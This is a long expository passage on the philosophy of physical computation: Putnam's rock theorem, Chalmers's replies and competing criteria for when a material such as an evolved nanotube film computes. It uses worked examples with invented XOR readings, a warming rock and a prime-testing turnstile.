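Even with a user present, the film isn't yet computing species in AR theory's sense. The PC already has the right species for every training flower and uses the film's answers only to decide which configuration to keep, so this is engineering. The score of each new configuration, though unknown until the PC tests it, measures how well this film performs. It isn't a computed answer, because the film isn't standing in for an abstract process that would have produced the same number.

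Once the search is over, a botanist might measure an unidentified iris, type in the four numbers and read the species off the screen. The botanist is now the user, and the PC is part of the machine. The botanist doesn't need to have seen the rule that turns centimetres into volts, as long as Mohid's records include it. If a technician set the voltages by hand without knowing that they represented flower measurements, the technician would be part of the computer, like the players of the gene-sequencing game.

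The accounts can differ on whether the film computes when nobody reads the answer. For example, the output might move a flap that drops each flower into one of three bins. By analogy with the control systems, the flap and bins could be a proxy for the machine's owner, and the film would be computing. Under Fletcher's conditions, it would compute only if an agent also observed the outcome. On Piccinini's account, the answer depends on whether sorting flowers by a rule is the film's function, and one could argue that the search gave it that function. Anyone making a claim about such a machine should therefore say who chose the encoding and decoding, which hardware applies and reads the voltages, and who or what uses the result.

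## Why some encoding can always be found

The invented XOR gate gave readings of 0.21, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.25 volts for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and its decoding counted anything above 0.5 volts as a 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.23 volts makes the same readings give OR, because only the reading for 00 then counts as a 0. With a threshold of 0.72 volts, only the input 01 gives a 1, so the film computes "B and not A", where A is the first bit and B the second.

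If only readings between 0.23 and 0.3 volts count as a 1, the film is an AND gate. There are 16 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the four inputs, and because the four readings all differ, some decoding produces each assignment. Anyone who can choose the decoding after seeing the readings can therefore find any two-input gate in this film, or in any other object that responds differently to each of the four inputs.

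### Putnam's theorem

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof of a much more general claim, that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A system is open if outside influences can reach it, which is true of nearly every system. The main proof covers automata that, once started, run without input.

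Putnam used his proof to attack the theory that to have a mind is to implement the right automaton. On that theory, a rock that implements every automaton would have a mind. The proof also bears on any claim that an object computes, and *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) treats it as a fundamental challenge to the field of unconventional computing.

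Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes Putnam's proof at length and sets out its assumptions. The main physical one is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, where a total state includes every physical detail of the object. Putnam argues that radiation from some natural clock always reaches the object and leaves it slightly different. Chalmers accepts this for the sake of argument, though he notes that several signals might cancel each other out.

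The proof also needs a generous standard for implementation. Any collection of total states may count as one physical state, and the object implements the automaton if these physical states follow one another in the right order during the chosen period. This is a version of the mapping account, on which a system computes whenever its physical states can be matched to computational states so that the transitions agree. The proof then runs as follows:

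1. Choose an object, a period of time and an automaton, and work out on paper the sequence of states the automaton goes through.
2. Divide the period into as many intervals as the sequence has steps.
3. For each interval, collect all the total states the object passes through. No total state recurs, so no two collections overlap.
4. For each state of the automaton, merge the collections from every interval in which the automaton should be in that state, and give the merged collection that state's name.
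5. In every interval, the object is now in a physical state with the right name, so it follows the automaton's whole sequence.

Suppose a rock warms steadily in the sun for six minutes. Its temperature can stand in for its total state, because the rock never has the same temperature twice. One automaton alternates between states A and B, and another cycles through states A, B and C.

| Minute | Temperature of the rock | Name for the two-state automaton | Name for the three-state automaton |
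|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 to 10.1 °C | A | A |
| 2 | 10.1 to 10.2 °C | B | B |
| 3 | 10.2 to 10.3 °C | A | C |
| 4 | 10.3 to 10.4 °C | B | A |
| 5 | 10.4 to 10.5 °C | A | B |
| 6 | 10.5 to 10.6 °C | B | C |

For the first automaton, the temperatures in minutes 1, 3 and 5 count as A and the rest as B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, as required. During the same six minutes it also implements the second automaton.

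Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "10.0 to 10.1, or 10.2 to 10.3, or 10.4 to 10.5 degrees" isn't a real state of a rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Ordinary computers also group physical states, since a high voltage covers a huge number of arrangements of electrons. The names of the states stay the same throughout the day, contrary to what some critics have supposed. Putnam uses times only to pick out the states, and a temperature of 10.25 degrees counts as A at any hour.

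John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, an early word processor. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, points out that Searle asserted this without proof, and that Jack Copeland later supplied one, though Copeland himself rejects the mapping account it relies on. Copeland observed that the argument is essentially one the mathematician Max Newman had used against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman argued that if we know only that the relations among some things have a certain structure, we know little more than how many things there are. Given enough molecules, one can always pick out relations among them with the structure of WordStar.

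### What the rock lacks

The rock followed the sequence this time, but if a cloud in the third minute had held its temperature at 10.25 degrees, it would have stayed in A when it should have moved to B. Even without clouds, a rock at that temperature would probably warm in the morning and cool in the evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses a similar rock to make this point. The sun moves the rock from one state to the next.

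Putnam tried to show that each of the rock's states causes the next. He argued that a perfect mathematician who knew the rock's state and everything acting on it from outside could work out how it would change. Chalmers replies that the mathematician's knowledge includes outside influences that arrive during the next interval, so it is hardly surprising that the mathematician can work out the next state.

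The automaton may also have states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose the two-state automaton has three more states, where C leads to D, D leads to E, and E leads to itself. A run that starts in A visits only A and B, so Putnam's procedure assigns no temperature to C, D or E. One could assign 30 degrees to state C and 31 degrees to state D, but we have no reason to expect a rock at 30 degrees to go to 31. Chalmers concludes that the rock has matched only one run of the automaton, and he compares such a system to a wind-up toy or a videotape. A video of someone adding 2 and 3 on a calculator shows the right answer, but a viewer can't use it to add other numbers.

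Putnam anticipated part of this reply. He said that claims about what would have happened depend on how similar one possible world is to another, and that this similarity is too vague to settle anything. His objection seems to miss Chalmers's requirement, which is only that the system go from A to B in all or most situations in which it is in A, as with any law of nature. That doesn't involve ranking possible worlds. Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, but defends a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, that an open system implements a single run of an automaton over a limited time.

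People who call an evolved circuit an XOR gate are claiming much more than a single run, because the circuit has to give the right output for each of four inputs. The rock had no inputs. Searle's wall fails in the same way, because WordStar would have responded differently if the user had pressed another key, and Chalmers thinks the wall almost certainly would not have changed to match.

### A clock and a dial

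Chalmers shows that the problem remains, at least for automata without inputs, even when implementation has to cover every starting state and hold reliably. Under his stricter standard, every state of the automaton must have a physical counterpart, and every transition must hold however the system came to be in the state it starts from. He proves that any system containing a clock and a dial meets this standard for every automaton without inputs.

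A clock here is a part that reliably moves through a long series of distinct states, whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that one can set to any of several positions and that stays where it is put. A stopwatch taped to a combination lock would do. For the five-state automaton, the names could be:

| Position of the lock | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
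| 2 | C | D | E | E |

With the lock at 1, the pair alternates between A and B. If someone had set the lock to 2, the pair would have started in C and gone through D to E. So every state has a counterpart that reliably leads to the right successor. This fails only when the stopwatch runs out of states, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out and continues the naming indefinitely.

He attributes this result to the simplicity of automata without inputs. Such an automaton can only follow a chain of states that ends in a loop, so it has very little structure for a physical system to match. Inputs add structure because the same state can lead to different next states. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that behaviour. He didn't claim that every object implements every such automaton,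 because our purposes limit what can count as an input or an output.

Chalmers finds that even this is nearly true if the system has a dial and keeps a full record of its inputs. The record puts the system in a different state after each sequence of inputs, so one can match each state to the one the automaton would have reached after the same sequence. His example is a device that outputs 0 whatever number it receives. With a dial and a record, it also implements an automaton that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Chalmers considers this result counterintuitive and then requires that the parts of an automaton's state correspond to separate parts of the device.

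This is a reason to be cautious in claiming what happens inside an evolved film. Correct outputs may support the claim that the film computes XOR, but not that it first computes OR and AND and then combines them. A PC that logs every input would supply the record in Chalmers's example, but the log contains no information about how the film works.

### Descriptions fitted afterwards

Horsman and colleagues also deny that the rock computes, but their reason is that nobody could use it to find anything out. They describe a common way of crediting strange materials with computing, by which even a stone can evaluate the gravitational constant. Someone sets the material going, decides when it has finished, measures it, and only then picks a computation and a representation that connect the start to the end.

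Horsman and colleagues object that someone who needs the final state to decide which calculation took place isn't using the system to predict anything. Someone had to write down A, B, A, B, A, B before assigning the letters to the rock's temperatures, so reading the sequence back from the rock adds nothing. Tomorrow the rock may start at 14 degrees, and the letters will have to be assigned again. A computer needs one encoding and one decoding that work on future runs without adjustment. Horsman and colleagues do allow people to fit descriptions while developing a device. On their view, a film's owner can choose its threshold after a first set of readings, provided the owner doesn't change it afterward.

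The stopwatch and lock do better than the rock because the names assigned to their states stay correct on every run. But whoever assigned those names had to work through the automaton on paper from each starting state, so we learn nothing new from the names either.

Schweizer accepts almost any mapping, and holds that there is no deep fact about whether an object really computes. Yet he agrees that describing a desktop computer in computational terms makes it far easier to predict, while describing a stone that way has little practical value. So Horsman and colleagues mostly agree with him about which objects are useful, but they disagree with him about whether that use is part of what computing is.

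### A turnstile that tests for primes

The ability to predict isn't enough to rule out trivial cases, however. Fletcher supposes that a person, who can clearly represent things, uses a legitimate theory to describe a rock. If the rock has enough possible states, some encoding will still fit an arbitrary problem to that description. Restricting the theory or the representation therefore doesn't help while the encoding and decoding are unrestricted. Fletcher also asks why the encoding and decoding couldn't be merged with the representation to make a new representation.

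An invented example shows how this can happen without refitting. A turnstile has a counter that goes up by 1 each time someone pushes through, and its theory is simple and well tested. To find out whether 16 is prime, the user sets the counter to 16, pushes the arm once and reads 17. The user then decodes the reading by subtracting 1 and answering "yes" if the result is prime. The result is 16, so the answer is "no". This method gives the right answer for every number the counter can handle, including numbers nobody has tried, so the square commutes and the user learns something new.

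The same method works for any function. Let E be the encoding, C the rule the device follows and D the decoding, and suppose that different inputs always lead to different final readings. To make the device compute any function f, define the decoding of a reading y as

D(y) = f( E⁻¹( C⁻¹(y) ) )

where the −1 means running a step backwards. Then D(C(E(x))) = f(x) for every input x. In words, the decoding works back from the reading to the original question and then answers the question itself. The device only has to keep different questions apart, which a row of labelled jars could do. This is also why the four different readings of the invented film could yield all 16 gates.

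Fletcher requires that an agent be able to grasp the encoding and decoding. This excludes encodings that use names for a rock's total states, because nobody could list them. But the turnstile's decoding would meet the requirement, because anyone who knows what a prime is can follow it.

### Which earlier computing counts

Horsman and colleagues' 2018 reply, that the rock has computed none of the answers, works better here. Whoever named the rock's states could have used any other rock, but would then have had to work out a new table of names without help from either rock.

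They compare the rock to a stopped clock. One could insist that its hands show the right time under a suitable representation, but finding that representation would require a second clock, which would do all the measuring. A clock that is five minutes slow is different because its user makes only a small, fixed correction to each reading, and the clock does the rest of the measuring. By this standard the turnstile is like the stopped clock, because all the testing for primes happens in the decoding.

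Fletcher agrees that this is intuitively right, but points out that AR theory has no rule to support it. A rule that counted the work of making the table as part of the computation would have no clear stopping point, because someone may have used a computer to make the table, and other people had to build that computer. If all earlier computing counted, a laptop would not be a complete computer, because engineers used other computers to design it. Neither would an evolved film, whose configuration comes from a search on a PC.

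The regress looks less serious if one asks which answers the earlier work had already produced. The person who made the rock's table had to work out every entry, while the engineers who designed a calculator chip didn't work out the sums its owners would later enter. So one could count earlier work against a device to the extent that the work had already produced the device's answers. This also explains why a table is a poor substitute for a computer when there are many possible inputs. A table for a function of two bits has four entries, but one for a function of 30 bits has more than a billion, and someone has to work them all out.

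This rule leaves some hard cases. For example, a calculator might store a table of sines and estimate the values in between, so someone else computed part of each answer years ago. But the rule gives a sensible result for the flower sorter. The search never had the species of the 75 test flowers, so any correct answers beyond those expected from guessing must come from work done when the flower is presented, either in the film or in the PC.

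## Choosing which encodings to accept

The prime-testing turnstile gives its user correct answers under a fixed encoding, but the turnstile does none of the testing. Judging whether a device computes therefore requires further conditions on which encodings and decodings to accept. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly to avoid the conclusion that Putnam's rock computes everything.

Three cases help to compare the conditions. The first is the rock warming in the sun, with successive tenths of a degree named A, B, A, B. The second is the invented XOR film, which outputs 0.21, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.25 volts for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and whose owner counts anything above 0.5 volts as a 1. The third is a laptop adding two numbers, which any sensible condition should allow.

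### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual account considers what a system would have done from other states as well as what it did, and requires the relations between these states to have the same structure as the computation's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, its defenders include Copeland, whose *What is computation?* (1996) defines computing as executing an algorithm. The device must stand in the right kind of modelling relationship to a formal specification of the algorithm and its supporting architecture, and Copeland considers the key problem to be separating standard models from nonstandard ones. Matthias Scheutz replied that, under a certain interpretation, a wall still computes by Copeland's definition.

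A causal account requires that if a computational state s₁ leads to s₂, then being in a physical state that maps onto s₁ must cause the system to enter one that maps onto s₂. The best argument for this requirement is in Chrisley's *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (1995). We use computational descriptions to predict what a device will do next, and without a causal link between its states we'd have no reason to expect an interpretation that fits now to keep fitting. Chrisley also wants the physical form of the inputs and outputs fixed in advance. If an output is a character on a video display, his office wall can't produce it, because changing the state of the wall doesn't change the display.

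The rock fails both conditions, since the sun changes it from state A to state B and a cloud could prevent that change. The laptop passes, and so does the XOR film if each pair of input voltages reliably produces the right reading.

Schweizer objects that when people compute by hand, the states don't seem to cause one another. His example is a Turing machine that moves right along a row of 1s, writes another 1 in the first blank square and returns to the start, so a row of two becomes a row of three. Someone who sketches each step on paper has carried out the computation, but no sketch causes the next. Schweizer thinks the same is true of the patterns that appear on his screen when he types the steps into a document. Chrisley had considered an animated Turing machine on a screen and concluded the opposite, that the screen depicts a Turing machine but isn't one.

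Schweizer's example of sketches on paper is weaker than it looks, because the person reads each sketch before drawing the next and would have drawn something else if the row of 1s had been longer. The sketches therefore depend on one another through the person, although Schweizer is right that nobody could trace the causes through the person's brain. By contrast, if someone altered one frame of the animation on the screen with a marker pen, the next frame would be the same as before. The animation can't be given a new input, which seems a good reason to side with Chrisley.

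Schweizer also asks how many untried inputs a device must be able to handle. No physical machine can handle every input an abstract Turing machine accepts. For example, a six-digit calculator can't add a million to a million. He concludes that any cut-off is arbitrary. But a claim with a stated domain already has a cut-off. The XOR claim covers four inputs, and the claim about the calculator covers numbers of up to six digits.

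He adds that Mark Bishop has extended Putnam's method to any finite set of counterfactuals chosen beforehand. This is a serious worry for a gate with only four possible inputs. Chrisley's requirement about inputs and outputs limits this worry, because the film's owner must say before switching the film on which voltages stand for 01 and what reading will count as a 1.

### Separate parts for separate states

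Causal conditions are still too easy to meet when a computational state is a single label, as Chalmers found with his clock and dial. He therefore proposed the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of smaller states, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. A rule determines each item's next value from the old list and the inputs. Chalmers requires a physical system that implements such an automaton to have a separate region for each item, and every transition to hold causally, including transitions from combinations that never occur in a particular run.

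This makes an implementation hard to fake. Suppose an automaton has three parts, each of which depends on the other two. A fake implementation could work only if every part recorded the previous state of all three, so that somebody could assign the right names afterwards. The records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, which no practical device could hold. Chalmers admits that a large enough fake would still satisfy his definition, and he leaves open how to fix the definition.

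Curtis Brown argues that finite automata of this kind still have trivial implementations if they have no inputs. He also points out that they can perform any computation in a single step. If the film computes XOR in one step, from two input electrodes to one output electrode, there is no inner structure to check, so Chalmers's condition requires little more than the causal condition.

If the owner claims that the film first computes OR and NAND and then combines the results, the film must meet a much stricter requirement. One region's state would have to carry the OR, and another region's state the NAND. Nobody knows where such regions might be, and the same nanotubes might serve both operations. The rock can't implement any interesting automaton of this kind, because its parts all warm together.

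Even a laptop doesn't straightforwardly satisfy the rule about regions, because with virtual memory an item of data can move from one physical location to another while the computer tracks it with a pointer. Chalmers suggests loosening the rule for such cases, or treating the memory in two stages, with a purely mathematical relation between the automaton that has pointers and the one that doesn't. A similar allowance could perhaps cover a film that spreads each intermediate result over its whole area, but we would need to know how the film does this before applying the looser rule.

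### Mechanisms that can make mistakes

In Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to follow a rule, and it must consist of organised components, each with its own function.

The mechanistic account is attractive because it allows a device to get a sum wrong. On this account, a calculator that returns 7 for 2 + 4 has malfunctioned, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly computed some other function. Similarly, if the film's reading for 11 drifts from 0.25 to 0.55 volts, its decoded outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 1. These match OR, but the film's owner would consider it faulty.

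The laptop passes and the rock fails, since a rock has no components with functions. The film is hard to classify. If we treat it as a single component in a device that also includes the electrodes and the readout, the device looks like a mechanism. If the film itself must have functional components, nobody can say whether it does. Some paths of nanotubes may carry the signal while others do nothing, but the search never assigned functions to any of them.

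Schweizer objects that the standards of correctness come from people. An artefact's function depends on what its designers intended, and in biology he thinks people read purpose into a process that has none. This is a problem for anyone who wants computing to be a feature of matter alone, but less of one for someone judging an evolved film, because the program that scored the film during the search records what counted as a right answer. People chose that standard, but anyone can look it up, and the owner can't quietly change it when the film drifts.

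### States that reveal too much

Causal and counterfactual conditions still allow every object to compute something, because some simple automaton will fit any causal process. Anderson and Piccinini proposed a stricter "robust mapping account" in 2024, with three conditions drawn from physical information theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives them in roughly this form:

1. The system has physical states, in its subsystems, for every value of every variable in the computation.
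2. Whenever one physical state leads to another, the matching computational states follow in the same way.
3. Each physical state that maps onto a computational state is exactly as informative about the course of the computation as that computational state is.

The third condition matters most, and the rock fails it because its temperature gives more information than the letter does. Someone who knows that the rock is at 10.45 °C can tell that this is the third A, but someone who knows only that the two-state automaton is in A can't tell whether it is there for the first time or the third.

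Applied strictly, the condition also seems to exclude the film. An XOR gate outputs 0 for both 00 and 11, but the film reads 0.21 volts for 00 and 0.25 volts for 11, so the exact voltage shows which input it received. If electrical noise shifted every reading by up to 0.1 volts, this extra information would largely disappear and the film would come closer to meeting the condition, but it would be odd if noise made the film a better computer.

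The best reply is probably to apply the condition to the film together with a switch that trips at 0.5 volts. The switch is either on or off, so its position shows the bit but not how the bit arose. The gates in a laptop similarly restore each signal to a standard high or low voltage. On this reading, the condition is a sensible engineering demand that the larger device meets and the film alone doesn't.

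### States that stand for something

On semantic accounts, only representations can count as computational states. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan for this is "no computation without representation". Oron Shagrir defends a view of this kind, and his work on objects that implement several automata at once shows what such a view could contribute. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir asks whether theories other than Chalmers's can avoid such cases.

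Suppose the owner of the XOR film reverses every label, so that 0 volts on an input means 1 and an output above 0.5 volts means 0. The same film now computes XNOR, which is true when the inputs are equal. Both descriptions are equally causal and reliable, so we can't use a causal condition to choose between them, but we can use what the voltages stand for. Like the film, the laptop passes because people use its voltages to stand for numbers.

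Whether the rock computes depends on what counts as representation. If one state represents another whenever the two reliably occur together, the rock's temperature represents how long the sun has been shining, and the rock may count as computing. AR theory excludes the rock because it requires that something actually use the representation, but many semantic accounts don't require this.

Critics of the semantic account point out that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't specify what symbols mean. A Turing machine follows its rules whether its 1s stand for apples or for nothing. Frances Egan replies that the relevant contents are mathematical, so a high voltage stands for the number 1 and needn't stand for anything in the world. This suits a logic gate well. But on her view, a computational theory of the system ascribes these contents to it, and someone could ascribe numbers to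 the rock's temperatures too. Her reply therefore answers the critics' objection but makes the semantic account less useful against triviality.

### Short rules and weak decoders

Chrisley suggests limiting how complex the interpretation may be compared with the program. Suppose someone claims that a steel ball is running Mycin, an early expert system for diagnosing infections, using a description of the ball's states that takes up a thousand times as much disk space as Mycin. Even if the description gave all the right diagnoses, the person using it would be doing the computing rather than the ball, so a limit of this kind seems reasonable.

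In 2019, Millhouse proposed a precise measure of a mapping's simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the computational description from the physical one. Millhouse prefers the mapping for which this program is shortest. The film scores well because its decoding is a comparison with one number. The laptop also scores well because its manufacturer can describe the coding of bits in a sentence.

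Unfortunately, the rock also meets the condition for the simple pattern, because "Call the first tenth of a degree A, and then alternate" is a very short rule. The condition excludes the rock only when someone credits it with a long, irregular sequence that has to be written out in full. The turnstile passes even more easily, because a program that subtracts 1 and checks for divisors takes only a few lines.

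Length is also a poor guide for very small functions. The same film computes XOR with a threshold of 0.5 volts and "B and not A" with a threshold of 0.7 volts, and the two thresholds are equally long to write. The practical difference is that any threshold between 0.25 and 0.69 volts gives XOR, while "B and not A" requires one between 0.69 and 0.74.

The turnstile example suggests limiting what the encoding and decoding can compute, whatever their length. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed such a limit when discussing the claim that a waterfall plays chess. One can match the water's movements to the moves of a good game, but this requires a procedure that turns a chess position into a state of the waterfall and a later state back into a move. Aaronson requires that this procedure not be powerful enough to solve the chess problem by itself. The test is then whether a chess program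 that uses the waterfall plays better or faster than one without it. He conjectures that it wouldn't, which would mean that the waterfall contributes nothing.

The turnstile fails this condition. The rock also fails, because a decoder that can identify alternate tenths of a degree can already produce A, B, A, B by counting. A laptop passes, because reading digits off a screen takes much less work than adding them.

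The film passes only because its decoder is limited to a single threshold. No single threshold on a weighted sum of the two inputs gives XOR, so something between the inputs and the readout must have combined them nonlinearly. A decoder with two thresholds could get XOR from a film that merely added its input voltages. The sums would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the decoder would accept only values between 0.5 and 1.5.

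The main difficulty is that computer scientists usually measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. This measure is of little use for a gate with two inputs, or for chess on a board of fixed size, because a finite table could hold all the answers. Chess can be extended to ever larger boards so that the measure applies, but for a small film one has to compare the decoder directly with the function, as with the single threshold.

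### The automaton a system naturally implements

These conditions all start with a computation that someone has already named. In *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation*, Zoran Konkoli instead starts with a physical system and asks which automaton, or automata, it naturally implements. Konkoli responds to Putnam's theorem by considering how people could put a system to practical use.

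Konkoli defines the natural implementation as the one that gives the largest computing power and has the lowest realisation cost. He puts both criteria into mathematical form and presents a general algorithm for finding the automata that meet them. Putnam's mappings may all exist, but the realisation cost of running a word processor on a wall would far outweigh the computing power gained.

The film's 16 possible gates can illustrate the idea, with an invented measure of difficulty: how precisely the film's owner must read the output to get each gate. A gate that always gives 0 requires no precision, but has no computing power. To get OR, the owner must distinguish 0.21 from 0.25 volts, and to get "B and not A", the owner must distinguish 0.69 from 0.74. Only XOR and its inverse, XNOR, respond to the input without requiring either of these fine distinctions, because they use just the wide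 gap between 0.25 and 0.69 volts. By this measure, the film naturally computes XOR or XNOR, as one would hope after a search for XOR.

With little effort, the rock can serve as a crude thermometer, but any richer automaton would need a table of names that takes a lot of effort to produce. A laptop offers great computing power for very little effort per calculation.

However, a decoding that gives a more powerful automaton might need a laboratory voltmeter, while one that gives a weaker automaton needs only a cheap switch. Anyone applying the definition therefore needs a way to weigh power against cost. The natural function may also change when better instruments become cheap, which is awkward if "natural" is supposed to describe the material alone. This does little practical harm, since someone choosing a device for a job has a budget anyway. But a film can be usable for a function that isn't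 its natural one. Konkoli's question seems most valuable before the search begins, as a guide to what a material might be good for.

### Groups of states that stay together

Dehghani's July 2026 paper contains two conditions that are easy to confuse. One is about how physical states are grouped, and the other, called closure, is about what controls the system.

The grouping condition, met earlier as a way of allowing for variation in voltages, is

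Π( F(x) ) = G( Π(x) ) for every state x in a stated set U.

Here F is the physical change, Π is the rule that puts physical states into groups, and G is the abstract rule. In words, states grouped together must stay together. For noisy systems, Dehghani requires the gap between groups to be more than twice the measurement uncertainty, and each transition to succeed with at least a stated probability. The aim is to replace AR theory's freedom to choose representations with a restriction from the physics.

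In steady sunshine, the rock meets the basic condition. If it warms by a tenth of a degree every minute, every temperature in a tenth-of-a-degree range labelled A moves into a range labelled B a minute later. But the two groups touch at 10.1 °C, so they aren't separate, and a passing cloud disrupts the transitions. A laptop avoids both problems because its high and low voltages are far apart and its gates tolerate small variations in them.

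The film's owner can partly test its grouping without a theory of the material. They can measure F by trying many voltages that count as 0 or 1, repeating each one, and checking whether the output ever crosses the threshold. A single reproducible failure within U refutes the claim. Confirming it is harder, because the condition covers every state in the set, and two states that look the same at the electrodes may differ inside. For example, charge left over from an earlier input might change the next output. Repeating the tests in different orders can reveal such differences but can't show that none remain. With a theory of the material, the owner could work out which internal differences matter and how long they last.

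Dehghani does this for droplets that bounce on a vibrating bath. Each bounce makes waves that later steer the droplet, so the bath holds a fading record of where the droplet has been. Because the decay rate is known, one can calculate when two records become indistinguishable. If they start 20 times further apart than the smallest detectable difference, this takes about three decay times. The same calculation for the film would require first measuring how its memory fades.

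Closure requires the system to choose its own next operation. In symbols,

xₙ₊₁ = F_C(yₙ)( xₙ ),

where yₙ is the state of a readout inside the system and C(yₙ) is the operation that this state selects. The droplets fail. A sudden shift in the timing of the bounces makes a droplet retrace its path and erase its waves, but the experimenters impose the shift. The film fails too, because a PC chooses the signals it receives. A laptop passes, since the result of one instruction can determine which instruction it carries out next.

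A simple calculator that waits for its user to press every key would also fail closure, yet it plainly computes. Dehghani accepts such cases because closure is a condition on autonomy, and a system can meet it while only switching back and forth between two operations. Failing closure therefore shouldn't count against an encoding. Checking closure for the film needs only a wiring diagram, which shows that the PC is in control. But anyone who claimed that a material selected its own operations would have to find the internal state responsible and show that changing it changes what happens next.

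### Computation as an interpretation

Schweizer accepts almost any mapping and rejects the search for a correct condition for choosing among them. He treats a computational description as a stance we adopt towards an object, much as Daniel Dennett treats talk of beliefs and desires as a tool for predicting behaviour. Engineers describe parking ticket machines and traffic lights as simple automata without asking about their inner causes. An old clock can be a timekeeper, a thermometer or a doorstop, depending on who describes it and why.

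His best argument concerns error. Suppose a device gives the right sums for 50,000 inputs, but an unnoticed fault makes it give wrong answers for some larger numbers. One could say that it computes addition badly, or that it computes a slightly different function perfectly. The physics is the same under either description, because the device obeys the laws of nature even when it goes wrong, just as a chess player does when making an illegal move. The wrong answers count as mistakes only by a standard that people apply to the device.

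Preston argues in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that devices are digital computers because somebody has assigned labels to their internal states, but that they still literally compute. Similarly, a piece of wood can really be a bishop, although only the conventions of chess make it one.

Schweizer considers an interpretation useful if it lets the user read off something that follows from the computation but wasn't built into the mapping. The user must be able to set the device to a chosen starting state and tell its important states apart, preferably for a wide range of inputs. He regards these as practical aims that vary from case to case.

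Someone judging a film needs to know whether a particular interpretation, chosen before the test, will give them answers they didn't already have. Schweizer's view gives them no reason to drop that requirement, though it does suggest that they should say what they want the film for before choosing how strict to be. His disagreement with the other accounts matters less here than it seems to, because they don't need to know whether the film computes in some deep sense that holds for every purpose.

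### The verdicts

In the table, "the film" means the film at its chosen configuration voltages, with the threshold at 0.5 volts.

| Condition | Warming rock | XOR film | Laptop | Can one check it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and counterfactual, with inputs and outputs fixed in advance | Fails | Passes if all four inputs work reliably | Passes | Yes, within the stated domain |
| Independent parts (Chalmers) | Fails for any interesting automaton | Passes for XOR in one step, unknown for inner steps | Passes, with an allowance for virtual memory | Only for the input and output parts |
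| Mechanistic (Piccinini) | Fails | Unclear, because nobody knows its components | Passes | The function from records, the components no |
| Robust mapping (Anderson and Piccinini) | Fails | Seems to fail alone, may pass with a switch | Passes | Only for states one can measure |
| Semantic | Depends on the theory of representation | Passes | Passes | No, one has to know how people use it |
| Short mapping (Millhouse) | Passes for A, B, A, B | Passes | Passes | Roughly, from the written encoding and decoding |
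| Weak encoder and decoder (Aaronson) | Fails | Passes with one threshold | Passes | Yes, from the encoding and decoding |
| Natural automaton (Konkoli) | Nothing richer than a thermometer | XOR or XNOR, if precision is the cost | A very powerful automaton | In part, by measuring costs and responses |
| Grouping preserves transitions (Dehghani) | Fails once noise counts | Not established by four readings | Passes | One can refute it but not prove it |
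| Closure (Dehghani) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Yes, if the controls are outside the material |
| Usefulness (Schweizer) | Of little use | Useful if it gives new answers | Useful | Yes |

An outside check can also look for flexibility. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) proposes a test, inspired by the Turing test, of whether an object can be made to behave in different ways. A rock would do poorly because it behaves like a rock for as long as it remains one, even though someone might build a computer out of its particles. A film that can be switched from XOR to AND by changing its configuration voltages would do better. But a lack of flexibility shouldn't disqualify a gate, since one that can do only one thing may still do it correctly.

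The owner of an unexplained film can reasonably start by requiring the causal condition, fixed inputs and outputs, and a decoder too weak to compute the function on its own. Together these requirements exclude the rock and the turnstile, and the owner can apply them without knowing what happens between the electrodes. Claims about steps inside the film need evidence beyond its outputs.

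## Measuring how much of the work the material does

Even when a film gives XOR with a single threshold, the result may be due mostly to the search, which tried many settings and kept one that matched. Selecting settings this way can supply the answer, much as the calculation done in decoding supplied it for the prime-testing turnstile.

### What a search can find by chance

A hypothetical box gives four different readings for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, ranked in random order. Its owner can put one threshold anywhere and choose whether readings above it count as 1 or as 0. The threshold can separate the highest one, two or three readings from the rest, and each split gives two functions, one for each choice. Including the two functions that give the same answer to every input, the owner can produce 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 of the 16 two-input functions.

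XOR is one of the eight if 01 and 10 have the two highest readings or the two lowest. Any of six pairs of inputs could have the two highest readings, and two of those pairs give XOR, so the box gives XOR with probability 1/3. If the owner can choose among ten electrodes with independent readings, the chance that at least one gives XOR is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 per cent.

Four-input parity is harder. The task is to tell whether an odd number of four bits are 1, so its table has 16 rows, eight of them with the answer 1. The eight odd inputs must have the eight highest readings or the eight lowest, which happens with probability 2/12,870, or 1/6,435. A search of a million random settings should still find about 155 hits. At 32 milliseconds per input, the time Mohid allowed for each flower, that search would take about six days.

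These figures assume that the four or 16 readings always differ, that noise never changes their order, that every order is equally likely, and that the settings or electrodes are independent. Real materials are unlikely to meet the last two assumptions. For example, if raising either input voltage always raises the output, then 00 gives the lowest reading and 11 the highest, and no single threshold gives XOR. Electrodes on one film also share currents, so ten of them may provide far fewer than ten independent chances. An evolutionary search builds on settings that were nearly right instead of sampling at random. The figures therefore indicate how much selection alone could achieve, but they don't predict what nanotubes will do.

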